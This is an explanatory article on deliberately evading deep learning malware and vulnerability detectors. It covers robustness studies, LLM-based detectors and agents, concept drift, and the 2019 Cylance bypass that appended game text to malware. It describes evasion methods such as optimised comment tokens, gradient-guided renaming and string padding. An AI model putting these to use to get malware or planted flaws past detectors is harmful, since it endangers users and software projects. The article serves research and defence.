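# Deliberate evasion of deep learning detectors for malware and vulnerable code

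## How the detectors read code, and what an evasive variant is

Deep learning models, neural networks that learn from large sets of examples, now classify a great deal of code that no person has time to read. A malware detector labels a file or program malicious or benign, and antivirus companies use these labels to decide what may run on a customer's machine. A vulnerability detector predicts whether source code contains a security flaw, a task that software engineering papers often call defect detection. Software teams have begun to run vulnerability detectors on proposed changes to their shared code and to reject any change the model flags.

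Both sorts of detector make mistakes without any help, but attackers can also cause them deliberately. Someone who has written malware, or who needs flawed code to pass a check, can keep rewriting the code without changing what it does until the detector labels it safe. This is called evasion, and it involves changing the input but not the model. A behaviour-preserving change (many papers say "semantics-preserving") is an edit that alters how code is written but not what it does, and a variant is the program that results from one or more such edits.

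The idea of evading a detector is older than deep learning. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) recall in *Adversarial Examples* that spammers added characters to their emails to get past filters, and that researchers later fooled image classifiers with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* that code has no equivalent of an invisible edit. Researchers instead require that an edit not change what the program does. This condition is harder to meet, because slightly brightening a pixel still leaves a valid picture, while changing one byte among a program's instructions may stop the program from working. Park and Yener (2020) stress this difference throughout *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*.

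### What the models take in

Classic malware scanners compared files with a database of signatures, fingerprints that analysts had extracted from known samples, so they could catch only malware that somebody had already found. Learned detectors are meant to catch malware that nobody has seen before. Park and Yener sort the inputs to these detectors into static features, which a tool can extract without running the file, and dynamic features, which come from running it in a sealed test environment (a sandbox) and recording its system calls, network traffic and changes to other files. Static detectors avoid the cost and delay of a sandbox.

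Static inputs range from simple to complex. MalConv, a neural network by Raff and colleagues, takes a file's raw bytes up to a fixed length and learns which patterns matter. Other models take n-grams (runs of n consecutive bytes or instructions), counts of machine instructions, lists of the operating-system functions the program calls, or a graph of the paths execution can follow. Some convert the bytes to pixels and classify the resulting image. Drebin, a detector for Android apps, records a one or a zero for each of a long list of traits, such as a permission the app requests or a function it calls. A support vector machine, a much simpler classifier than a neural network, then separates malicious apps from benign ones.

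Models for source code start from text and differ mainly in how much of its structure they are given. *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) divides published detectors into token-based and graph-based ones. A token-based model receives a function as a flat sequence of words and symbols, while a graph-based model receives relations between the function's parts. The graph usually starts from the abstract syntax tree, which *Deep Learning Aided Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) defines as a tree whose nodes each represent one syntactic construct. Inner nodes typically represent loops and conditionals, and leaves represent variable names and constants. Further edges can record the order in which statements may run (control flow) or which value feeds which computation (data flow). In *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), Shimmi,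 Okhravi and Rahimi reviewed 98 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that graph-based models were the most common.

A language model can do either job, because almost any input can be written as text. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) writes out code graphs as lists of which node connects to which, so that language models can read them alongside the source code. Malware needs an extra step first, because a compiled program is not readable. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) ran Windows programs through Ghidra, which reconstructs approximate C code from machine instructions, and had language models classify the result. Microsoft's August 2025 announcement, *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, describes a system that works more like an analyst.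 A language model examines a file function by function, calls decompilers and sandboxes as needed, and records evidence for its verdict. Microsoft plans to include the system in Defender, its security product, according to its *Project Ire* page.

The basic measure for all of these detectors is clean recall, the share of harmful inputs a detector catches when nobody has altered them to evade it. Accuracy would be misleading, because if 95% of the functions in a collection are sound and 5% are flawed, a model that labeled every function safe would be 95% accurate. Clean recall depends heavily on the test set. Project Ire caught 83% of the malicious files in a public collection of Windows drivers, but only 26% of the malware among nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify. Nobody had altered the files in either test specifically to evade Project Ire.

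### Why a static detector relies on proxies

The user of a malware detector wants to know whether a program will do harm, but no detector can answer that correctly for every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

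Fred Cohen reached the same limit for viruses by a direct argument. He defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by putting a copy of itself, possibly altered, into them. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposes that some procedure D correctly decides whether any program is a virus. A program could then run D on itself and infect other programs only if D decides that it is not a virus. D would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. A similar construction rules out any procedure that always correctly decides whether two altered copies of a virus are equivalent. Cohen argues that monitoring behaviour does not avoid the problem either, since some programs turn viral only on particular inputs, which a monitor would have to recognise by their appearance. The journal version, *Computer Viruses* (1987), claims that defence is infeasible in large classes of systems.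 Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review such proofs and list other undecidable tasks, including recognising when a program unpacks hidden code and detecting behaviour that waits for a trigger.

These results show only that any detector which always gives an answer is wrong about some program. They don't show how many such programs there are or how hard they are to find, and they allow for a tool that errs on one side only, for instance by flagging everything it cannot clear. Cohen noted that a suitable scheme can catch any particular virus and that a suitable virus can evade any particular scheme, and was willing to accept some false alarms and misses in exchange for catching a large number of viruses. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "[i]mpossible doesn't mean hopeless". Undecidability explains why no detector is perfect, but explaining why attackers evade detectors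 so easily requires looking at what the models learn.

Vulnerability detectors have a further limitation because they often see too little of the program. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed 81 papers and found that 88% of them define the task as deciding whether a single function contains a security flaw. They then examined functions from the most popular datasets and concluded that more than 90% of them can't be judged without seeing the surrounding program. One of their examples is a function that divides by a number it receives from its caller. The same code crashes the program if a caller passes in zero, but is safe if every caller checks the number first.

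Models trained on these datasets still score well, so they must be picking up something other than the flaw. This is usually called a proxy, a trait that accompanies harm in the training data but isn't the harm itself. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, ignoring order and structure, and got results comparable to those of the best published models. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reports a similar problem with VulDeePecker, an early deep learning vulnerability detector. Its training data contained artefacts, such as particular buffer sizes, that appeared with only one of the two labels, and the researchers found that the comma was among the tokens that most influenced its verdicts. Malware also has ambiguous traits. Microsoft notes that both malicious and benign software use protection against reverse engineering, and that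 no program can check a malware verdict, so the final test is expert review.

Proxies are still useful, because real malware does have traits in common and a detector that learns them will catch plenty of it. But proxies become less reliable over time. Chawla and Prasad found that even a language model they had trained for the task did notably worse on newer malware. A malware author can also change many proxies without changing what the code does. The two Python functions below both add up the positive numbers in a list.

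```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > 0:
            s = s + p
    return s

def f(a):
    i, out = 0, 0
    while i < len(a):
        out += a[i] if 0 < a[i] else 0
        i += 1
    return out
```

The two versions return the same total for any list of numbers. Their token sequences have little in common, because the names differ and the second version drops `for` and `in` and adds `while`, `len` and `else`. A syntax tree leaves out spacing and comments but includes the new loop. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* also tests a form of the graphs that drops every name and constant and keeps only the shape. Renaming `prices` to `a` would not change that form, but swapping the loop would. The data-flow graphs are probably the most alike, since in both versions the positive items feed a running total, though the counter `i` adds nodes. In a compiled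 language, the bytes would usually differ too.

Suppose that in some training set, functions that fetch items by position, as `a[i]` does, were flawed more often than the rest. This is plausible, since reading past the end of an array is a classic error in C. A detector trained on that set might rate `f` as riskier than `total`, although neither has a flaw. Reversing the rewrite could make a flawed function look safer.

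### Average error and worst-case error

Programmers often produce variants of code without intending to mislead a detector. This accidental variation comes from personal style, refactoring (tidying code without changing its function), compilers and the passage of time. An attacker can use the same kinds of edits, but chooses them to mislead the detector.

To put this exactly, let x be a harmful program, and let m(v) be 1 if the detector misses a variant v and 0 if it catches it. Honest developers would write some versions of x more often than others; call that distribution H(x). Call the set of variants that an attacker can reach A(x). Then:

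```
accidental error = average over x of [ average of m(v), v drawn from H(x) ]
deliberate error = average over x of [ maximum of m(v), v in A(x) ]
```

Because m is either 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 if even one reachable variant gets through. The deliberate error is therefore the share of harmful programs that have at least one such variant. Most papers report the attack success rate, which is the share of initially detected programs that a particular attack gets past the detector. Ramakrishnan and colleagues set up the same contrast for models of code in general. Their "k-adversary" can apply a sequence of k changes from a fixed list, chosen to maximize the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is.

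If a detector catches any single variant of a harmful program with probability 0.95, an honest developer who writes one version has a 5% chance of it being missed. An attacker can make 50 variants and needs the detector to miss only one. If the outcomes are independent, the detector catches all 50 with probability 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of success. Fourteen variants are enough for better than even odds. With a better detector that catches each variant with probability 0.99, the attacker needs about 255 variants for the same 92% chance.

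The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is rarely true because variants of one program share most of their traits. If the verdict depends on a trait that none of the fifty edits changes, the detector catches all fifty variants or misses them all, and the attacker's chance stays at 5%. If the misses overlap little enough, the chance can reach 100%. A catch rate of 95% per variant is compatible with anything in between. That rate may also be an average over programs that are not equally easy to detect. Suppose a detector always catches half of all harmful programs, however they are written, and catches each variant of the other half 90% of the time. The overall rate is still 95%, but fifty independent tries succeed for only about half of the programs.

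Instead of guessing, an attacker can do far better with a guided search, which uses the results of earlier tries, or the model's own parameters, to choose the next edit. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the difference on a task unrelated to security, predicting a function's name from its body. One of their models scored 37.8 out of 100 on unaltered code, measured by F1, which combines false alarms and misses. Renaming one of a function's parameters at random lowered the score by 0.3 points. Choosing the new name with the model's gradients, which indicate how its error responds to each part of the input, lowered it by 3.0 points. For most of their eight types of edit, the guided choice lowered the score 2 to 15 times as much as the random one, and a single guided edit often did more damage than five random edits in a row. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving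 Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, found a similar gap in vulnerability detection, where random tokens in code comments produced evasion in 13.2% of cases and optimised tokens did so in 91.5%.

However, nobody can compute the true worst case for a realistic detector. With a vocabulary of 5,000 names, a function with three arguments has about 125 billion possible renamings, before any other edit. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the general search problem is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient method for solving it is known. Researchers therefore report the worst of the attacks they tried. Sun and colleagues measure what they call complete resistance, which is the share of the vulnerabilities a detector catches in unaltered code that it still catches under all five attacks they tested. A sixth attack could lower that share but could not raise it, so any published figure for worst-case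 robustness probably overstates how robust the detector is.

### What attackers know, and why they bother

How well a guided search can work depends on what the attacker can see. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may have query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive labels or confidence scores. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, and regards white-box analysis mainly as a way to test a system against a worst-case adversary. Black-box attackers who receive confidence scores, rather than only labels, can see whether an edit moved the verdict in the right direction.

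An attacker with no access to the target can still try a transfer attack, which means building a variant against one model and using it against another. Yuan and colleagues describe attackers doing this to commercial services whose internals they cannot inspect. It probably works because models trained for the same task pick up some of the same proxies. Transfer can also save money. Sun and colleagues estimate that optimising one type of edit directly against a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 20 hours on a high-end processor, so even an attacker who has the model may prefer to work on a smaller one.

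The fifty-variant calculation also depends on feedback. An attacker who sees the verdicts can pick out a variant that passed. A malware author who can't see them can still send all fifty variants to different victims, but someone who gets only one submission and no feedback beforehand has a 5% chance of passing.

Malware authors try to evade detectors because malware is useless to them if the victim's antivirus blocks it. Park and Yener treat obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code to impede analysis, as normal practice among malware authors. But the variants must still run and do their damage, which limits the edits malware authors can make. A malware detector faces opponents as soon as it is deployed, so its worst-case error is the one to worry about.

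Most of the flaws that a vulnerability detector is built to find come from honest developers, who do not know the flaw is there and would welcome a correct warning. The adversary here is rarer, and may be a malicious contributor who plants a flaw in a shared project or someone who has to get code past a scanner that has already flagged it. Sun and colleagues study the second case, in a setting where no human reviews the model's decision. They leave open whether disguising an old flaw takes less effort than writing a new one that the scanner would miss.

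*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes evasion by defenders. Attackers run vulnerability detectors on released software to find flaws they can exploit, so developers rewrite their own code before release to make the detectors fail. The rewriting leaves the flaws in the program. The researchers tried their tool, Antiagent, on 40 programs. They concede that the same edits could hide flaws from a legitimate security review, and they plan to release the tool only after looking into each applicant's intended use.

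For most of the source code that a vulnerability detector scans, though, nobody is choosing among variants, so the right measure is the average error over ordinary versions. Wang and Christodorescu, whose work Ramakrishnan and colleagues build on, found that even standard refactorings reduce the accuracy of deep models of source code.

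## Ordinary changes to code, with no attacker

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) measured how much accuracy vulnerability detectors lose when code is changed by ordinary edits, and whether extra training restores it. They chose the edits in advance and applied them to every function regardless of the model's output, so their results estimate average error.

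### Training on one change and testing on another

Risse and Böhme tested six models that read a function as a sequence of tokens. Five were the highest-ranked entries with public code on CodeXGLUE, a leaderboard for models of source code. The sixth was GraphCodeBERT, which was also trained on data-flow graphs. All six are small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. The largest, CoTexT, has 222 million parameters.

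Risse and Böhme used two datasets, one from CodeXGLUE and the VulDeePecker collection. The CodeXGLUE dataset contains about 26,400 C functions from the video tool FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU, and 45.6% of them are labeled vulnerable. The VulDeePecker collection contains 61,600 C and C++ samples, of which 17,700 are flawed. Before using this collection, they removed clues to the label, such as comments containing the word "bad" above flawed functions.

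Some of their 11 behaviour-preserving changes affect only names and layout, such as renaming the function, adding white space or deleting comments. Others insert code that never runs, reorder the function's parameters, move its body into a second function, or paste in a piece of training code as a comment. The eleventh picks one of the other ten at random for each function. Their first algorithm works as follows:

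1. Train a model on the original training set and score it on the original test set.
2. Apply one change to every function in the test set and score the same model again.
3. Apply that change to the training set as well, train a new model on the result, and score it on the changed test set.
4. Score the new model on test sets that contain each of the other changes instead.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every change and average the losses.

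The models did worse in step 4 than in step 3, which suggests that training on a change does not teach a model to ignore surface traits in general. The table gives averages over the six models, and the lower rows show the difference from the top row in points.

| Training set | Test set | CodeXGLUE (accuracy) | VulDeePecker (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.7 | 87.2 |
| Original | Changed | −2.5 | −4.3 |
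| Same change as test set | Changed | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Different change | Changed | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Risse and Böhme found that training on the same change recovered 69.0% of the loss shown in the second row on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different change increased that loss by 30.2% and 77.5%, respectively. On CodeXGLUE, the increase was only 0.7 points of accuracy, although all six models got worse.

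The 77.5% is harder to interpret because it seems to be an average of percentage changes calculated separately for each model. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker grew from 0.6 points to 2.0, more than tripling, while GraphCodeBERT and another model, VulBERTa, lost slightly less than before. Comparing the mean losses in the table gives an increase of about 37%.

When Risse and Böhme trained the models on a broader, random mix of changes that left out only the one used in the test set, the models regained part of their accuracy. But some changes on the list are very similar, such as two ways of inserting a comment, so the models may have needed to generalise very little.

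The effect of a change also depended on the model. Adding white space lowered accuracy by less than one point on average, while adding a call to a new function lowered it by between 1.8 and 18.1 points. The changes did not always cause the same kind of error. On VulDeePecker, the share of flawed samples that GraphCodeBERT missed rose by 15.3 points when only the test set changed, while its false alarms hardly increased. On CodeXGLUE, the models' average recall did not fall, but the false-alarm rate rose by 3.5 points. An attacker needs the detector to label flawed code as safe, and edits not chosen for that purpose often make it label safe code as flawed instead.

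### Flawed functions and their fixes

A detector that recognises a flaw should change its prediction once the flaw is gone. Risse and Böhme's second algorithm tests this with pairs of functions.

The VulnPatchPairs dataset contains 26,200 C functions. Half are flawed functions from CodeXGLUE, and the other half are their repaired versions, retrieved from each project's history. The evaluation algorithm trains one model on the standard training set and another on the pairs, then scores both models on both test sets.

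The models trained on standard data averaged 65.7% on the standard test set but only 43.4% on the pairs, where guessing would score 50%. VulBERTa did best on the pairs, at 52.7%. Training on the pairs raised the average on them to 59.8% but lowered the average on the standard test set to 55.9%.

A patch usually changes a few lines and leaves the rest of the function alone. A detector that relies on the function's names, length or style therefore finds almost the same traits in both versions and gives both the same label, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Let R be the share of pairs in which both labels are right, and W the share in which both are wrong. Then:

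```
accuracy = 1/2 + (R - W) / 2
```

A detector that gives the same answer before and after every patch has R = W = 0 and scores exactly 50%. An average of 43.4% means that W exceeded R by about 13 percentage points, so the models cleared the flawed version and flagged the repaired one more often than they got both right. Reliance on traits that the patch leaves unchanged can't explain this. One possible reason is that the models had learned to treat long, complicated functions as risky, and many patches add a check, which makes a function longer and gives it more branches.

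Some of the labels are wrong, which limits the score any detector could reach. Risse and Böhme examined 100 functions labelled as vulnerable and confirmed a flaw in 68, found none in 23 and could not decide on 9. Even if none of the other 32 had a flaw, a perfect detector would score about 84% on the pairs, because its answers would match half of the labels in the mislabelled pairs.

### Code metrics and newer language models

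Some evidence supports the suspicion about long functions. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) compared language models with 23 code metrics, which are simple counts such as the number of loops, local variables or pointer operations in a function. They used PrimeVul, a collection of about 224,500 C and C++ functions, of which only 6,062 are flawed. A classifier given only these 23 numbers reached an F1 score of 20.3, against 20.7 for UniXcoder, the best language model they trained for the task. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach more than 90% of the classifier's score. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model not trained for the task, scored 5.3, barely above the 4.4 for random guessing.

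Equal scores don't prove that the models rely on the same traits. Weissberg and colleagues therefore also took the preceding and following edits to each function from its project's history and measured how much each edit changed the metrics and the model's prediction. Changes in the metrics accounted for 42% of the variance in UniXcoder's prediction shifts, and for 38% and 25% in those of two other models, PDBERT and LineVul. Real edits can also add or remove a flaw, so some of these shifts may have been justified.

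The figure was close to zero for the two largest models that Weissberg and colleagues trained, each with about 7 billion parameters. They suspect that these models use other simple features, because a deeper analysis of the code should have given better results, and the models' results were no better. That is plausible, but the experiment does not identify any such features.

In other work from 2025, behaviour-preserving changes generally still caused errors, but the size of the effect varied. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which renaming, reordering or reformatting made detection worse. *LLMxCPG* (2025) describes a language-model detector whose robustness to four such changes depended on the dataset. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most models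 lost performance but UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average, whereas in Risse and Böhme's earlier experiments on CodeXGLUE it had lost more than any other model. The later tests used different edits, including reversing comparisons and converting loops, so a model's robustness to one set of edits is a poor guide to its robustness to another.

Newer detectors do better on pairs of flawed and repaired functions, though not by much. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) used PrimeVul pairs to test two detectors that run on the language model GLM-5.3-Flash. Their own detector, REVA, applies a small trained classifier to the model's internal activations and reached 60.0% accuracy. VulTriage, which has the model reason over several calls, reached 59.2%. REVA labeled both versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and reversed the labels in 2.3%, while VulTriage labeled both correctly in 26.0% and reversed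 them in 7.6%. Random guessing would produce each outcome 25% of the time. The newer detectors rarely reverse the labels, but they still give both versions the same label in about 75% of pairs for REVA and 66% for VulTriage.

The strongest current systems are agents, language models that run tools and work through a project over many steps. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, tested several agents on known flaws in real projects. To succeed, an agent had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version but not the repaired one, so guessing that the code was flawed was not enough. Agents sometimes succeeded on one version of the software and failed on a neighbouring version with the same flaw. In Mongoose, a networking library, a developer moved some code into a helper function, which left two related calls in separate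 files. The agent found the flaw in the version before this edit, but in the version after it, the agent followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

Zhu and colleagues then collected 21 recurring kinds of edit from about 2,000 real commits (recorded changes to a project) and had a language model apply them to other projects. They reran each project's tests and the known crashing input to check that the code still behaved the same way and still had the flaw. The edits did not depend on where the flaw was. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex agent, succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original code and 36.8% on the edited code. Across six combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%.

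The choice of tasks may account for part of this drop. Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code. This favours originals that happen to suit the model, so rewritten versions would tend to be harder. In a small test on four tasks, making four of the edits in reverse also lowered success, which is expected if the originals were unusually easy. But reformatting the code left success at 66.7%, so not every rewrite makes the tasks harder. Whatever the true size of the drop, the agent's success clearly depended on how developers had arranged the code around the flaw.

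### Drift in malware detectors

The programs that malware detectors classify also change over time. Operating systems add functions, developers adopt new habits, and malware families appear, evolve and die out. Researchers call this concept drift. Sometimes only the mix of programs changes, and the old rule for telling malware from benign software still works. In other cases the rule stops working, for instance because benign apps begin to request a permission that used to be typical of malware.

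Researchers at Birzeit University and the University of Central Florida followed this process over 13 years in *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026). They used KronoDroid, a dated collection of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. It includes about 78,000 apps that ran on real phones and 64,000 that ran in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. For each app they had 166 static features, such as the permissions it requests, and 288 dynamic features, which count its system calls. They trained seven kinds of classifier, four of them neural networks, under three arrangements:

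- train and test on apps from the same year;
- train on one year and test on later years without any update;
- retrain on all data up to a given year and test on later years.

Without updates, accuracy fell as the gap between training and testing grew, most steeply for detectors trained on apps from 2008 to 2011. The researchers then tested whether ageing detectors also become easier to evade. In a transfer attack, they trained a simple substitute model, used its gradients to choose which features to change, and ran the altered feature lists through the seven classifiers. Accuracy under attack fell further below its same-year level as the gap in years widened, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.76.

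Part of that fall is the ordinary loss of accuracy, since an app that a detector already misclassifies usually stays misclassified under attack. But in several tests on static features, accuracy fell faster under attack than on unaltered apps. The researchers changed only lists of features and never built modified apps, so they can't tell how many of these evasions would work in practice.

They conclude that retraining eases the effects of drift without removing them. Their averages support this for static features but not for dynamic ones:

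| Features | Apps ran on | Clean accuracy, no updates | Clean accuracy, retrained | Accuracy under attack, no updates | Accuracy under attack, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Real phone | 86.1% | 87.4% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| Static | Emulator | 80.7% | 82.7% | 49.8% | 56.3% |
| Dynamic | Real phone | 78.2% | 69.3% | 77.3% | 66.6% |
| Dynamic | Emulator | 74.3% | 60.5% | 72.8% | 57.2% |

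The researchers suggest that data from early years may interfere with learning about recent apps. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on only the latest three years also gave lower clean accuracy on dynamic features than training on a single year. The attack could change each system-call count by at most one, which gave it little chance of altering a verdict, so the small difference between the clean and attacked scores for dynamic features is weak evidence of robustness.

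Retraining on static features did not make the attack less effective. On real phones, the attack overturned 18.2% of the correct verdicts from detectors that were not updated and 23.6% of those from retrained detectors. The retrained detectors scored higher under attack partly because they classified more of the unaltered apps correctly.

Vulnerability detectors probably also become less accurate as code changes. Lbath and Amini found that REVA was 66.2% accurate in cross-validation on older functions and 60.0% accurate on the later test set, and they attribute the drop to newer code.

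Drift in malware is partly deliberate, since malware developers rewrite their programs to get past the detectors in use. But the developers whose apps are in KronoDroid had never seen the classifiers in this experiment, so they could not have chosen their changes to mislead those classifiers.

### What past data cannot measure

Ordinary code changes don't depend on a detector's output, so the detector's operator can estimate the resulting errors from past data. If a detector misses 50 out of 1,000 flawed functions drawn at random from ordinary development, its true miss rate is probably between about 3.6% and 6.4%. An operator with dated samples can also hold back the latest year's samples from training, measure how far accuracy falls on them, and expect a similar fall next year if code keeps changing at the same pace.

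Detectors could also flag code that looks unfamiliar. In *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, Bui and Yu (2021) distinguish edits meant to mislead a model from inputs that merely differ from its training data. They propose a score for recognising unfamiliar inputs so that the model can withhold a label, and report that training with this score also made models more resistant to adversarial edits. Those edits were standard program transformations, though, so the result is little evidence of how the models would perform against an attacker who searches for a variant that both misleads the model and scores as familiar.

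Detectors that are highly accurate on unaltered code still need to be tested against attacks. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI tools for code, compared six large language models and one smaller model as vulnerability detectors and found little correlation between accuracy on unaltered code and robustness to attack.

Testing more ordinary versions does not solve the problem either. If one in 10,000 ordinary versions of a flawed function gets past a detector, a test on 200 randomly chosen versions would find no version that evades the detector 98% of the time. An attacker needs only one such version. The attacker may also use edits that no honest developer would make, and no sample of ordinary code, however large, would contain them.

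## The bypass of Cylance's antivirus in 2019

CylancePROTECT is an antivirus product for businesses made by Cylance, which BlackBerry owned in 2019. It uses a neural network to recognise previously unseen malware. SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018) measured how well a May 2015 version of the network, without any updates, handled threats discovered later. Using the same model for years also gives attackers a long time to study it.

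On 18 July 2019, Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, published a way to evade Cylance's antivirus. Its report, *Cylance, I Kill You!*, describes how researchers copied text from a popular video game and added it to the end of malicious files. The antivirus then labeled most of those files benign, although the malware worked exactly as before. Skylight had given the vendor no chance to prepare a patch, according to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*.

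### How the product scored a file

Cylance shipped an encrypted copy of the model with the product. The Skylight researchers read the product's logs, reverse-engineered its code and consulted patents and public talks. They found that they could run the scoring code on any file, as often as they liked. This gave them nearly white-box access to the model.

The product gave each file a score from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign), in four steps:

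1. A parser extracted the file's properties, such as its timestamp, the functions it imports and its strings, which are stretches of readable text such as menu labels and error messages.
2. The product compared these properties with stored values. Each match raised or lowered one or more entries in a list of 7,000 numbers, the features.
3. Three matrix multiplications reduced the 7,000 features to 256 numbers, then to another 256, then to a single score.
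4. A separate check compared the file with a few dozen stored profiles of known programs. If the file was close enough to one of them, this check overruled the score.

In step 3, Skylight found matrix multiplications, each followed by a nonlinear function. This is a simple neural network, though Skylight thought the matrices approximated one.

The check in step 4 acted partly as a whitelist, a list of programs to let through. Skylight guessed that Cylance had added the check in a hurry to correct the network's mistakes. The CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability note VU#489481, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), attributes the whitelisting to uncommon design choices.

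### Why text from a game changed the verdict

The researchers first considered disguising malware as a whitelisted program, but gave this up because the check compared thousands of features, some of them very hard to alter. Then they noticed that many of the network's features depended on strings, which anyone can add to a file. The product stored only hashes of these strings (numerical fingerprints that can't be read back as text), so the researchers could not see which ones counted in a file's favour.

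One of the whitelist's profiles was named after a well-known game. The researchers suspected that Cylance might have later retrained the network to classify this game correctly, and that the network now gave too much weight to the game's text as a sign that a file was safe. When they added the text to a copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, the file's score rose from −852 to +999.

SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* attributes the network's bias to the whitelisting of the game. Skylight had offered this only as a guess, and it became less likely in September 2019, when the company reported that text from many other games worked just as well. The network had probably learned to treat text typical of games, or of commercial software in general, as a sign of a harmless file, which is reasonable unless someone has copied that text into malware.

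Addition can work because of how such a network combines evidence. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, show that the first layer of an ordinary neural network adds up a weighted contribution from each feature, so harmless features can cancel suspicious ones. A much simplified detector shows the effect. Here a higher score means more malicious, the reverse of Cylance's scale:

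```
malice = (suspicious traits) - 0.1 × (number of harmless traits)
flag the file if malice is 1.0 or more
```

A file with suspicious traits worth 3.0 and no harmless ones scores 3.0, and the detector flags it. Adding 21 harmless traits lowers the score to 0.9, so the file passes even though it still has every suspicious trait. Herzog and colleagues observed something similar inside DeepDrebin, a neural network that detects Android malware. When they added code from benign apps to malicious ones, the internal units that pointed towards malware were active 13% of the time, down from 28%.

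Attackers could add strings without the malware's source code, whereas removing its suspicious traits would have meant rewriting it. CERT warned that unsophisticated attackers could add strings to any program they could obtain. The same strings worked on most files, so attackers would not need to search for new ones each time.

### How often it worked

Skylight, Cylance and others gave different success rates:

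| Source of the figure | Files tested | Share labeled benign after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | The ten most common malware programs of May 2019 | 100% |
| Skylight Cyber | 384 malicious files | 88.54% |
| SecurityWeek, reporting Skylight's claim | The same 384 files | Over 83% |
| CERT Coordination Center, reporting others' results | Not specified | About 85% |
| Cylance, as reported by CERT Coordination Center | An internal test | 50% |

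The first four figures are compatible. Skylight reached 88.54%, or 340 of the 384 files, by adding the text to each file more than once. SecurityWeek's figure may come from an earlier round in which Skylight added the text only once, and CERT's is probably Skylight's result, rounded. A method that works 88.5% of the time would also succeed ten times out of ten in about 30% of such tests.

Cylance's 50% figure is harder to explain. Sampling error on 384 files is only about three percentage points, so chance can't account for the gap unless Cylance tested very few files. Cylance may have used different malware or added the text only once. CERT calls the figure a "bypass creation success rate", which may not measure the same thing, and gives no details of the test. CERT considered the attacker's effort low on either figure. An attacker who can test files privately can discard the failures.

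The two companies also disagreed about what the attack had defeated. Skylight called it a universal bypass. In its first notice, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed that the method could get past "the anti-malware component of the product". On 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) said in a longer statement that the bypass was not universal and affected one of several anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". It also listed the product's other protections, such as memory defence and script control. Skylight had run modified malware on virtual machines with Cylance installed, and nothing had blocked it. But "universal" was an exaggeration, since the network still caught 44 of the 384 files.

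### The fix and what it left open

Cylance added controls to the parser to catch tampering with features, adjusted the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. By 21 July the company had updated the scoring on its own servers, and it promised new software for customers' machines within days. These changes make the attack harder, but Cylance's description does not rule out that harmless features could still outweigh suspicious ones.

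CERT published its note on 1 August. It expected the patch to stop the specific strings that Skylight had used and to make similar attacks take more work. But it judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and advised customers not to rely on the patch alone. CERT had not tested the patched product, and based its judgment on successful attacks on neural networks that recognise faces and road scenes. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

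Cylance stated in the same note that the vulnerability "was fully remediated". The company later had SE Labs check the fix. According to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight's technique and some others, and the latest version of CylancePROTECT caught every variation. This is good evidence that the original attack no longer worked on that product, but weaker evidence that it would catch new ones, because the announcement does not give the number of files or describe the additional techniques.

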